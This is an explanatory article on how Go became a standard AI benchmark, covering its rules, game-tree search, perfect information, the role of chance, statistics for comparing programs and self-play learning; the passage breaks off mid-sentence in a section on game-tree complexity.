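# Why Go, with perfect information and no randomness, became a standard benchmark for AI research

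## Go, and why AI researchers test programs on games

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround the larger share of the board. It began in China more than 2,500 years ago and is called weiqi in Chinese, baduk in Korean and igo or go in Japanese. A 2016 survey by the International Go Federation found that over 46 million people knew how to play. Go has no dice, shuffled deck or hidden pieces. For decades it was the best-known game that computers played badly, until AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. During those decades Go became a standard benchmark for artificial intelligence (AI), a fixed task on which researchers can compare programs with each other, with earlier ones and with people.

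### The rules

One player has black stones and the other has white. Black starts on an empty board, and the two take turns placing one stone on a vacant intersection of the lines. The standard board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 intersections, or points. Beginners often use a 9×9 or 13×13 board. A stone never moves after it is placed, and it leaves the board only if the opponent captures it.

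Capture depends on liberties. A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along one of the lines; diagonals do not count. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain takes the whole chain off the board. In the diagram, X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point.

```
      Before                 After Black plays C3

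    A B C D E                    A B C D E
 5  . . . . .                 5  . . . . .
 4  . X O . .                 4  . X O . .
 3  X O . O .                 3  X . X O .
 2  . X O . .                 2  . X O . .
 1  . . . . .                 1  . . . . .
```

White's stone at B3 has black stones on three sides and a single liberty at C3. Black plays there and removes it.

Black's new stone at C3 now has only one liberty, at B3. If White could play there at once, White would capture the stone and restore the position on the left, and the two players could repeat these captures forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a player to recreate the position that stood just before the opponent's last move. White must first play somewhere else, preferably making a threat that Black has to answer. If Black answers it and leaves B3 empty, White may retake.

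Most rule sets also forbid a move that leaves the player's own chain without liberties, unless the move captures something. A chain enclosing two separate empty points is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both in one turn. This isn't written into the rules, but much of the fighting in a game is over whether a group of stones can enclose two such points.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Japanese rules, a player's score is their territory (the empty points their stones surround) plus the number of enemy stones they captured. Under Chinese rules, it is their territory plus their own stones on the board. The two methods almost always produce the same winner. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. Komi is 6.5 points under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese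 rules, and the half point prevents ties.

### Trees and evaluations

Go, like chess and checkers, is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers describe such games with a game tree, a branching diagram of all possible sequences of moves from a position. On an empty 5×5 board, Black can play on 25 points and White can reply on 24, so the tree has 600 branches after one stone each. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position; *Game Playing* (Epstein, 1999) puts it at about 35 for chess and 250 for Go.

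An evaluation function is a rule that estimates who is winning in an unfinished position. The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed an early one for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, then adjusted the difference between the two sides for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. He called his coefficients for these adjustments rough estimates.

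A program can choose a move by combining the tree with the evaluation function. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions from White's side. It assumes that Black will always pick the reply that is worst for White, so White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The program plays the move worth +1. This procedure, called minimax, works the same way at any depth, but the number of positions to score grows enormously. A program that owes its strength mainly to scoring huge numbers of positions plays by brute force.

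### Why chess and checkers

Shannon conceded that a chess program was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would help solve other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages and making decisions in simplified military operations. He thought chess was a good starting point because its moves and goal are sharply defined, its separate squares and pieces fit a digital computer, and it is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. People also generally believed that good chess takes thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that a machine can think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

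Nine years later, Arthur Samuel published *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), which described a program that could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. Samuel preferred a game to a real-life problem because a game lacks many complications of detail, and preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning. He also listed what a good test activity needs. There should be no known procedure that guarantees a win or a draw. (He estimated that following every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries.) The activity should have a definite goal and a measurable sign of progress toward it, such as the number of pieces left. Its rules should be definite and known, which Samuel noted is not true of many economically important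 problems. There should be existing knowledge to check the program against, and enough people should know the activity to understand what the program is doing. He added that matches against human opponents would help convince people who doubted that machines could learn.

Most of these reasons are about convenience. A researcher with one slow computer could start work on a game and tell afterwards whether the work had succeeded. Only two are about difficulty. Shannon wanted a problem of middling hardness, and Samuel required that nobody already know how to win. A game can remain convenient to study after it stops being difficult. The rules of checkers are as exact as they were in 1959, but in 2014 *Go-bot, go*, by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, listed checkers among the games that computers play perfectly, so it no longer meets Samuel's condition.

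Checkers, Nim and Go also had exact rules and a clear winner. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) makes this point in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* to challenge the researchers' own account of why they chose chess. He looks instead to the habits that had grown up around the game to explain the choice. Chess was popular and carried intellectual prestige, and several pioneers of computing played it. Its players had a standard notation and a large stock of recorded games, which programmers could feed to a machine. They also had numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so a programmer could show that this year's version was better than the last. Few people outside Asia played Go. Ensmenger's explanation is persuasive, but it partly reflects where the researchers lived, since Go players in East Asia had their own ranks, professionals and opening theory.

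### From chess to Go

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for correspondence chess at a Soviet physics institute, and he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had worked out much of their science on *Drosophila*, the fruit fly. They used flies because they were cheap to keep and bred a new generation in about two weeks, not because they needed better flies. According to Ensmenger, the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon brought the comparison into print in 1973, and it was commonplace by the end of that decade.

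If the comparison was right, chess should have taught researchers something about intelligence in general, but by the 1990s many of them doubted that it had. Minimax was easy to program and played better on faster hardware. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter responded by narrowing his idea of thinking, one of two reactions to such a machine that Shannon had foreseen. Hofstadter said he had once believed that chess required thought, but now realised that it did not.

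John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, criticized the way researchers had used chess. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared them to geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." In his view, chess programmers had given up methods that harder problems would require. Early programs had discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as people do, but a position had only about 40 moves, and a fast computer could examine them all. Human players also split a position into parts, study each more or less separately and then consider how they interact, which programs did not do. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as usual but the programs of the day could not search deeply. He thought Go already required players both to discard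 moves without examining them and to split up the position, and that computers were weak at it for that reason.

The case for Go is older than Deep Blue's victory. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that Go would be harder to program than chess. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes him as writing that Go's principles are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess, and depend more on judgment". Early programs supported his prediction. In the late 1960s, Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program to beat a human player, but its opponent was an absolute beginner. In 1978, Hans Berliner, who worked on both chess and backgammon programs, suggested that Go might be a "task par excellence for AI".

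*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) collects the positions of panelists at a major AI conference. One of them, David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International, argued that chess had been good for the field because it combined a complex reasoning problem with simple rules and a built-in measure of performance, but that faster hardware had since spoiled it as a test. He thought Go had every advantage of chess, with simpler rules and more complex reasoning, and predicted that a successful program would have to plan, search with a goal in mind and reason visually. No strong Go program existed yet to test these predictions. Wilkins thought an even better test would be a contest in which programs learn the rules of a new game only when the match begins, so that nobody can tailor a program to the game in advance, as they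 can with Go or any other single game.

After 1997, Go was the obvious example of a game that computers still played badly. Epstein gave two reasons for researchers to keep working on games. People enjoy games that draw on their mental strengths, and there were still some games that people played very well and computers did not. The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition, offered about $1.8 million for a program that could beat Taiwan's three best players aged 14 to 16 before 2000, and she reported that Go programmers expected the offer to expire unclaimed. In *Computer Go*, Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) saw the failure of existing methods as a reason to study the game. The methods that had worked for chess, checkers and Othello were useful in Go programs but could not make one strong, so work on Go would have to produce new methods, which would probably be useful elsewhere.

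Not everyone agreed that new methods were necessary. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes a later plan by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's main designers, to use brute force on Go as well. If the plan had worked, Go would have remained a convenient benchmark, but researchers would have learned little from the victory that they hadn't already learned from chess.

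### Convenient to study, hard to play

Chess and Go are both games of perfect information, meaning that players know everything that has happened in the game so far when they move, and neither game involves chance once play begins. These two properties, often given as reasons why Go was a good test for AI, can help explain why researchers chose board games, but not why they moved from chess to Go, because chess has them too.

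In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues charted how well computers played two-player games without chance or hidden information. Computers then played tic-tac-toe, checkers and the African game oware perfectly. They were superhuman at chess and Othello, level with the best professionals at Chinese chess, and as good as a strong professional at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. At Go, they played like strong amateurs on the full board but matched the best professionals on a 9×9 board. Both versions of Go lack chance and hidden information, so the full-sized game must have been harder because of the number of possible continuations or the difficulty of judging an unfinished position.

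A good benchmark must be both difficult and convenient. Tic-tac-toe is convenient, but a program can play it perfectly too easily for it to be a useful test. Understanding ordinary language was hard in 1991, but Wilkins complained that researchers in such fields could not easily tell whether the latest thesis improved on earlier work. Go let researchers measure progress on a problem they could not yet solve. It is not obvious how much perfect information and the absence of chance contributed to this, since poker also has exact rules and a clear winner, despite its hidden cards and shuffled deck.

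## Perfect information

A Go player can always see the whole position, unlike a poker player, who has to bet without seeing the opponent's cards. Game theorists express this difference with information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In *Games in Extensive Form*, Etessami defines a game of perfect information as one in which every information set contains exactly one position.

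*Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates larger information sets with Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker in which two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. If the first player has the queen, the opponent has either the king or the jack, and the first player has seen nothing that distinguishes the two deals. Both deals therefore belong to one information set, and the player has to follow the same plan in both, although the queen beats the jack and loses to the king. In Go, both players see every move as it happens, so the player to move always knows which position the game has reached.

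The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes perfect information, which is knowledge of the moves played so far, from complete information, which is knowledge of who is playing, what they can do and what they stand to gain. Poker players have complete information because they know the rules and what each hand pays, but they lack perfect information because they can't see each other's cards. Conversely, a child playing Go against a parent who secretly wants to lose sees every move but doesn't know the parent's payoffs.

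Writers on computer games sometimes use the terms differently. Bouzy and Cazenave put Go among the two-player games of "complete information" and leave out backgammon because its players throw dice. By the definitions above, backgammon has both complete and perfect information even though it involves chance.

### Backward induction

Suppose Black has two possible moves, L and R, and the game ends after White's reply. Each number is Black's winning margin in points, so a negative number means White wins.

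```
               Black
              /     \
             L       R
            /         \
         White       White
         /   \       /   \
       +3    -1    +2    +1
```

Black finds the best move by working up from the bottom of the diagram. After L, White can choose between +3 and −1 and picks −1. After R, White can choose between +2 and +1 and picks +1. L is therefore worth −1 to Black and R is worth +1, so Black plays R. Black could get +3, the best result on the diagram, only if White made a mistake.

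Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write it as a loop. The loop finds a position where every available move ends the game, chooses the best of those moves for the player whose turn it is, and labels the position with that move's result. It then deletes everything below the position, which makes it an ending, and repeats until only the starting position is left. The loop works on any finite tree if the players have perfect information.

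Zermelo's theorem is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. It applies to finite two-player zero-sum games with perfect information and no chance, in which each play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In any such game, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or each player can force at least a draw. A player can force a result if they can get it whatever the opponent does.

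The proof is short if draws are impossible. It works backward from the end of the game, where the winner is known. Suppose that after every move available in an earlier position, one player or the other can force a win. If one of those moves lets the player whose turn it is force a win, that player makes it and wins. Otherwise, the opponent can force a win after any move. One of the players can therefore force a win from the earlier position too, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. Apt and Simon deal with draws by running the argument twice, counting draws as losses for one player the first time and for the other the second time.

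In Go, the half point in komi prevents ties. If the rules also guarantee that the game ends, either Black or White can force a win from the empty board. The proof of this does not show which colour can force the win, or how.

Schwalbe and Walker translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found that it does not use backward induction, although many textbooks credit him with the method. They think the method first appeared in a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He answered that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. He reasoned that if it took longer, some position would occur twice, and the winner could have played the first time as they did the second time and saved the moves in between. In 1927 Dénes König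 pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that the opponent might not play the same way again. László Kalmár soon closed the gap, and Apt and Simon credit him with what seems to be the first rigorous statement and proof of the theorem about wins and draws.

### One value for each position

Backward induction gives every position a number. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, write it as v\*(s), the outcome from position s if both sides play perfectly. Measured as Black's winning margin, it is:

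```
v*(s) = Black's final margin      if the game is over at s
      = the largest v*(s')        if Black is to move at s
      = the smallest v*(s')       if White is to move at s
```

Here s' stands for each position that one legal move from s can reach.

Silver and colleagues write that all games of perfect information have an optimal value function, but the zero-sum condition matters as well. Apt and Simon discuss the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some good, in whole percentages, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the first player demands everything, the second gets nothing either way and has no reason to prefer accepting or refusing. Backward induction therefore gives two solutions, splits of 100 to 0 and 99 to 1, so the starting position has no single value. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because two moves that are equally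 good for one player are equally good for the other.

Since v\*(s) depends only on the position and what can follow it, someone who walks in on a half-finished game of Go can work out the best move without knowing why the players put their stones where they did. In poker, it matters why the opponent bet, because the bet is evidence about the cards. Different orders of moves in Go often lead to the same position, so programs commonly store the result of analysing a position and look it up later. Albert Zobrist, who wrote the early Go program that beat a beginner, devised an efficient way to do this. According to Bouzy and Cazenave, he gave each possible move a random code and combined the codes of the moves played in a way that ignores their order. The checkers program Chinook used a database of all positions with fewer than eight pieces, and could look up any of them regardless of what had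 happened earlier in the game.

An optimal player in such a game does not need to randomise either. Etessami presents Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that every finite game of perfect information has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Matching pennies shows how hiding a choice changes the best strategy. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If the second player sees the first coin, they can choose the opposite and always win. If the players choose at the same time, any predictable choice can lose, so each does best to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

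Bluffing also becomes unnecessary. A poker player can profit from betting on a weak hand because the opponent can't see it. In Go, everything needed to answer a trap correctly is on the board, so a trap may beat an opponent who misreads the position, but it can't improve the result that a player can force.

### Minimax and alpha–beta pruning

The minimax search that Shannon described for chess applies backward induction to part of the game tree, using an evaluation function's estimates in place of final results.

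Alpha–beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. In the tree above, suppose the program examines R first and finds that it is worth +1. It then examines L and finds the reply worth −1. White can choose that reply, so L is worth at most −1 to Black, which is worse than R. The program can skip White's other reply, since it can't raise L's value. If the program had examined the +3 reply first, it would have had to examine the −1 reply as well, so good ordering saves time. In a chess position with 35 moves at every turn, there are 1,500,625 ways to play the next four moves. With the best possible ordering, alpha–beta needs to score only 2,449 of the resulting positions. Real programs can't order moves perfectly, since that would require knowing the answer in advance, but they can often make good guesses.

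In 2001 Bouzy and Cazenave called alpha–beta the cornerstone of game programming and added that Go programmers were still looking for theirs.

Both methods rely on each branch having a value of its own. In matching pennies, the players choose at the same time, and a program that ignores the information sets gets the wrong value. It assumes that the second player will answer heads with tails and tails with heads, so it concludes that the first player always loses a point. But the second player can't tell the two branches apart, and the first player can break even on average by choosing at random.

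### Hard cases

Go still has perfect information under the ko rule, but a position has to include some history as well as the stones and the player to move. Two positions with the same stones and the same player to move can allow different moves, because the ko rule may forbid a capture in one and not in the other. Zermelo likewise treated two chess positions as different if a player had castled in one but not the other. Under the basic ko rule, players only need to remember the board before the opponent's last move. Some rule sets have a superko rule, which forbids recreating any earlier board position, so players have to remember all of them.

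AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, received the current board and the seven before it as input. According to lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman, Go is "not fully observable" from the current stones alone because the rules forbid repeating positions. The players have seen every move, so each information set contains one position and Go still has perfect information. But a program that stores values by the arrangement of the stones can make errors, because under superko the same arrangement may have different values after different histories.

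Repetition also affects whether the game tree is finite. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the ko rule as the reason that it is. The basic ko rule isn't enough, because it only prevents an immediate recapture, and players can still repeat a longer cycle involving three kos. Superko guarantees that the game ends, because no move may recreate an earlier board and there are at most 3^361 boards, with each of the 361 points empty, black or white. Without superko, one can follow Zermelo, who allowed chess games to go on forever and counted them as draws, which gives Go three possible results, like chess.

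In backgammon, the dice make the future uncertain, but both players see each roll. Etessami lists the game with chess as an example of perfect information. Kuhn poker would also have perfect information if the dealer turned both cards face up. The shuffle would still be random, but both players would know who held which card.

Simultaneous moves give a game imperfect information. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, and nothing stays secret after the players show their hands. Etessami draws it as a tree in which one player chooses first and the other then chooses without knowing which of three positions the game is in, so those positions form one information set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the exact timing doesn't matter as long as neither player knows the other's choice. The board game Diplomacy has imperfect information because its players also move simultaneously.

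Phantom Go comes closest to removing only perfect information from Go. The board, the way to capture and the way to win are unchanged, and there is still no randomness, but each player sees only their own stones. A referee tracks the full board, rejects moves onto occupied points and announces captures. After Black's first move on a full-sized board, White faces a single information set of 361 positions that White cannot tell apart, whereas in ordinary Go White would know which one had occurred. By White's second turn, there may be as many as 64,620 possible arrangements of Black's two stones. White can no longer look at the board and search for the best reply, because a good move against one arrangement may be bad against another.

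In *Quantum Go Machine*, Qiao, Gao and colleagues (2020) built a variant of Go that can contain chance, hidden information or both. A player places each stone on two points at once, and it settles on one of them when another stone comes next to it. The experimenters used pairs of entangled photons to decide which one. If both points are equally likely, neither player knows where the stone will settle, so there is chance but no hidden information. If one point is much more likely, the player who placed the stone can be almost sure of the result, but the opponent doesn't know which point is favoured. In one example, White has to move while two black stones are unsettled, and the four possible positions form one information set.

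### Games too large to solve

Knowing that Go has an optimal strategy does not help anyone play it if nobody can compute that strategy. Backward induction has to start from the end of the game, and no computer can work through every possible game on a full-sized board. Zermelo conceded in 1913 that the number of continuations in chess was a "practically insurmountable obstacle" to carrying out the analysis.

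Perfect information also helps programs that only approximate perfect play. Every Go position s has a definite value under perfect play, v\*(s), which an evaluation function can estimate even if nobody knows the exact value. Near the end of a game, or on a very small board, researchers can compute this value and measure the estimate's error. In Phantom Go, where players can't see their opponent's stones, the stones on the board don't determine how a player should value a position, because the player also has to consider what the opponent knows and which hidden arrangements are likely.

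A program can also start its search from the actual position, which both players know, and spend all its computing time there, without needing a strategy for the rest of the tree. If it is unclear who is winning, the program can look a few moves ahead and estimate later positions instead, which may be easier to judge. This is true both of minimax and of programs that examine only some of the moves, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree selectively from sampled continuations. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes how Monte Carlo tree search missed moves by design and still worked much better than minimax in Go.

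These advantages make approximation easier but aren't always essential. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. *AlphaZe∗∗* adapts AlphaZero's methods to games of imperfect information and describes the resulting baselines as "surprisingly strong".

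## The absence of chance

Go is also deterministic, meaning that the current position and the player's move always determine the next position. If Black fills the last liberty of a white chain, the chain comes off the board every time. In backgammon, by contrast, each player rolls two dice before moving, so a player can work out where the pieces will stand after a move but not which replies the opponent's roll will allow.

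*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) describes a software library of games for AI research that treats dice rolls and shuffles as moves by an extra player called chance. This player has no goal, picks each outcome with a fixed probability, and makes no moves in deterministic games.

Chance and hidden information are separate properties, and a game can have either, both or neither:

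| | Perfect information | Imperfect information |
|---|---|---|
| No chance | Go, chess | Stratego |
| Chance | Backgammon | Poker |

Stratego is the least familiar of these games. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various strengths and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, the players reveal them and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Anyone who could see both pieces would know the result in advance, so an attack on an unknown piece involves no chance, even though it may feel random. Phantom Go also has hidden information but no chance. OpenSpiel's *Available games* puts Battleship in the same category, along with Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see the opponent's pieces.

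### Random numbers inside a program

A Go program can use random numbers without turning Go into a game of chance. If it tosses a coin to choose between two moves, the coin affects which move it plays, but the rules still determine the resulting position. The program could also ignore the coin, whereas the rules of backgammon require players to use the numbers they roll.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat credits with bringing randomness into game search, evaluates a position by sampling games from it. If a program plays 1,000 random games from a position and Black wins 600, it may estimate Black's chances at 60%. That figure describes only the sampled games. Under perfect play, the position is either a win or a loss for Black, and the program samples because it can't compute which.

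Some randomness in the players is useful for testing. Two programs that always make the same choice in the same position will play the same game every time. A hundred games between them therefore give no more information than one, or two if they swap colours. To get varied games, a tester has to start from different positions or let the programs randomise some moves.

### What fixed rules save a researcher

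A researcher can write a simulator that applies the rules of Go exactly and needs very little computation. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), which is about backgammon, gives easy simulation as a reason to study board games in general. A random number generator can stand in for dice, so easy simulation depends more on exact rules than on the absence of chance. It doesn't depend on perfect information either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator for a strategy game with hidden information that runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor.

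Because Go has no randomness, a list of moves is enough to rebuild every position in a game, while a backgammon record also needs the dice rolls. With the rolls included, a backgammon game can be replayed just as exactly, but it is harder to work out what would have happened after a different move. New rolls would add luck to the comparison. Reusing the old ones only partly solves the problem because a roll that helps a player in one game may hurt at the same point in another, as *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) points out.

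The largest saving is in search. Suppose Black can choose move A, after which a coin toss decides the result, or move B, which leads to a certain result:

```
             Black
            /     \
           A       B
           |       |
         coin     +1
        /    \
      +6      -2
```

The value of A is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = +2. A is therefore better than B on average, even though Black will lose by 2 points half the time. Minimax with this averaging is called expectiminimax.

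Averaging over dice rolls makes the search tree in backgammon much larger. Tesauro counts 21 different rolls of two dice, with about 20 legal moves for each, or about 420 branches a turn, compared with Epstein's figure of 250 for Go. Four turns of backgammon have about 31 billion continuations, compared with 1.5 million for four moves of chess. Tesauro concluded that even the fastest supercomputers of the time could not search backgammon to a significant depth.

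Chance also makes it harder to learn from a result. In the diagram, a player who chooses A and loses has still made the right choice. To judge a move in backgammon, analysts play out each candidate position several thousand times with different rolls. Tesauro wrote that this usually took several hours of computer time for a single decision. In Go, a player who loses from a winning position must have made a mistake, although it may be hard to find.

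### How many games a comparison needs

Luck makes it harder to tell which of two players is better. A common rule of thumb for the number of games needed is:

```
n = (1.96 × standard deviation / difference)²
```

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary around their average, and the difference is the edge the tester wants to detect. The factor 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level. The formula squares the ratio because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many games.

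If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the standard deviation for evenly matched players is 0.5. Telling a 60% win rate from 50% means detecting a difference of 0.1, which takes (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.1)², or about 96 games.

If a poker player wins an average of 0.05 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit), with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, then distinguishing that edge from zero with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)², or about 154,000 hands. These figures are assumed, but the standard deviation can be higher in practice. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports about 13 big blinds a hand in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which would raise the total to about 260,000 hands.

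Chance explains only part of the gap between 96 games and 154,000 hands. A poker hand may be over in a minute, while a serious game of Go can take hours. The poker example also assumes a much smaller edge relative to the variation in results. If the better of two Go programs wins 51% of the games between them, it takes about 9,600 games to tell them apart.

Even 96 games may be too few for the original Go example. A player with a true win rate of 60% will pass the test only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many games. The formula also assumes that the tester fixes the number of games in advance. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated testers who kept checking the results and stopped as soon as they looked favourable. These testers reported a difference 61% of the time when none existed.

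### Removing some of the luck

The number of games needed is proportional to the variance, so a tester needs fewer games if some of the luck is removed from each result. Pollack and Blair did this in backgammon by playing games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the two sides swapped. Two identical programs would then always win one game each. *Seeding for Success* (2025) shows that this pairing reduces the variance unless every set of random events gives both sides an equal chance.

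In poker, a tester can also adjust each result for the luck of the cards. If an estimate values a good starting hand at +4 big blinds and an equally likely bad one at −4, the tester subtracts 4 from the player's result after the good hand and adds 4 after the bad one. These corrections average zero even if the estimate is wrong, so they don't favour either player in the long run, though a poor estimate removes less of the luck.

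Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, corrects for the player's own random choices as well as the cards, and averages over the hands the player could have held. It requires the tester to know at least one player's strategy, which is possible for a program but not usually for a person. In their no-limit hold'em experiments, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 68% and the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten, which would reduce the illustrative 154,000 hands to about 15,000.

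Better estimates reduce the variance further. Li and colleagues examined 71,439 hands played by programs based on language models and found that AIVAT typically reduced the variance by a factor of 54. That would bring the illustrative total down to about 2,800. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a factor of about 30, so 5,000 hands gave the same precision as 150,000 without the correction. Testing one version of a program without it would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000.

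Poker can still be a workable benchmark despite its randomness. *Game Arena* (2026) uses it alongside chess and the social deduction game Werewolf to compare current AI models, and applies variance reduction to the results. Go doesn't need a correction for lucky cards, but testers still have to run enough games for a reliable comparison.

### Short matches

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but five games is a small sample. Taken alone, the score gives a 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's win rate of about 28% to 99%. A player with a true win rate of 28% would win at least four games out of five in about one match in 40. If the players were evenly matched, each would have a 19% chance of doing so. Even a 5–0 result wouldn't quite rule out an even match by this standard, because its interval starts at about 48%.

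This calculation uses only the score and assumes a constant win rate. Experts can also study the moves, and a program's developers can test it in many more games. Both give better evidence of a program's strength than the score of a five-game match.

Dice make a short match an even less reliable test of skill. In 1979, Hans Berliner's backgammon program beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, in a short match. Bouzy and Cazenave attribute the win to some lucky throws. The former world champion Bill Robertie later estimated that the program would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against the best human players.

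### How chance can help a program learn

Dice make backgammon harder to search and its results harder to interpret, but they may have helped a program learn the game. In the early 1990s, Tesauro trained a neural network called TD-Gammon to estimate the result from each position by having it play against itself. After every move, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate closer to the new one or, at the end of the game, to the actual result. One version started with no knowledge of strategy and, after 200,000 games, played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program that had learned from expert games. A later version with some hand-designed inputs lost a 40-game session to Robertie by one point.

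During training, TD-Gammon always played the move it rated highest. A learning program that does this risks repeating the same few lines of play and never discovering better ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes TD-Gammon's success without deliberate exploration as "perhaps surprising", because researchers had found many cases where the same approach led to poor learning. Tesauro's explanation was that the dice kept taking the program into new positions.

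He thought dice helped in other ways too. Dice and the rule that players can only move their pieces forward ensured that even random play eventually finished a game, so the network always received a result to learn from. In a deterministic game without a rule against repetition, two bad players might repeat the same positions forever. Dice also make winning chances change more gradually between similar positions, which should make those chances easier for a network to learn. In chess or Go, moving one piece or stone can turn a certain win into a certain loss.

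Because Go is deterministic, programs that learn it from self-play need an added source of variety. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, adapted Tesauro's approach to a 9×9 board. They made the network choose its training moves at random, with better-rated moves more likely, and reduced the randomness as training went on. A backgammon program can play its best move every time and still reach new positions because of the dice, but a Go program that explores by random choice must sometimes play moves it rates lower, and those moves affect the results it learns from. Tesauro suggested starting training games from random positions as another way to add variety.

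In Schraudolph and colleagues' experiments, the design of the network mattered more than the absence of dice. Their first network needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak Go program. A network designed to account for the layout and symmetries of the board did so after 3,000 games. Both used random moves in training, so most of the improvement must have come from the design.

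Chess provides more direct evidence that self-play can suffer from a lack of variety. *KnightCap* describes a chess program that learned much better from opponents on an internet server than from playing itself. The version trained by self-play scored only 11% against the version trained on the server. The paper notes that a deterministic chess program tends to produce many similar games when it plays itself, but also that chess programs were too slow to play the hundreds of thousands of games TD-Gammon had used. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

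Pollack and Blair tested whether TD-Gammon's success owed more to backgammon than to its learning method. They replaced the method with a very simple one, which made small random changes to a network and moved it slightly towards the changed version if that version won enough games. The program won 40% of its games against a moderately good opponent. They concluded that backgammon had contributed greatly to TD-Gammon's success, but didn't think the dice alone explained this. Monopoly has dice too, but an early lead tends to grow, whereas in backgammon a few rolls can reverse the game until late on, which gives a weaker player a chance to win.

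According to *PureTD* (2026), some more recent backgammon programs have reached superhuman strength through self-play, but two others stopped improving too early. The developer of Raccoon, one of those two, reported that self-play from scratch levelled off well short of the established program GNU Backgammon, and got better results by training Raccoon to imitate GNU Backgammon's evaluations.

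## Why Go was harder for computers than chess

Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it is much larger. Players have more moves to choose from, and games last longer. Size is the usual explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because in 2001 programs still played badly on a 9×9 board, where Go is smaller than chess.

### Counting continuations

Game-tree complexity measures how large a search would have to be to solve a game. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) defines it as the number of positions at the bottom of the shallowest tree that includes every legal move and settles the result. Suppose White has 30 moves, and Black has 20 replies to each, one of which is always checkmate. A tree two moves deep then settles the result, and the complexity is 30 × 20 = 600.

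Nobody can build such a tree for chess or Go. Allis instead estimates its size by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average length of a game, counting each player's turn as one move:

```
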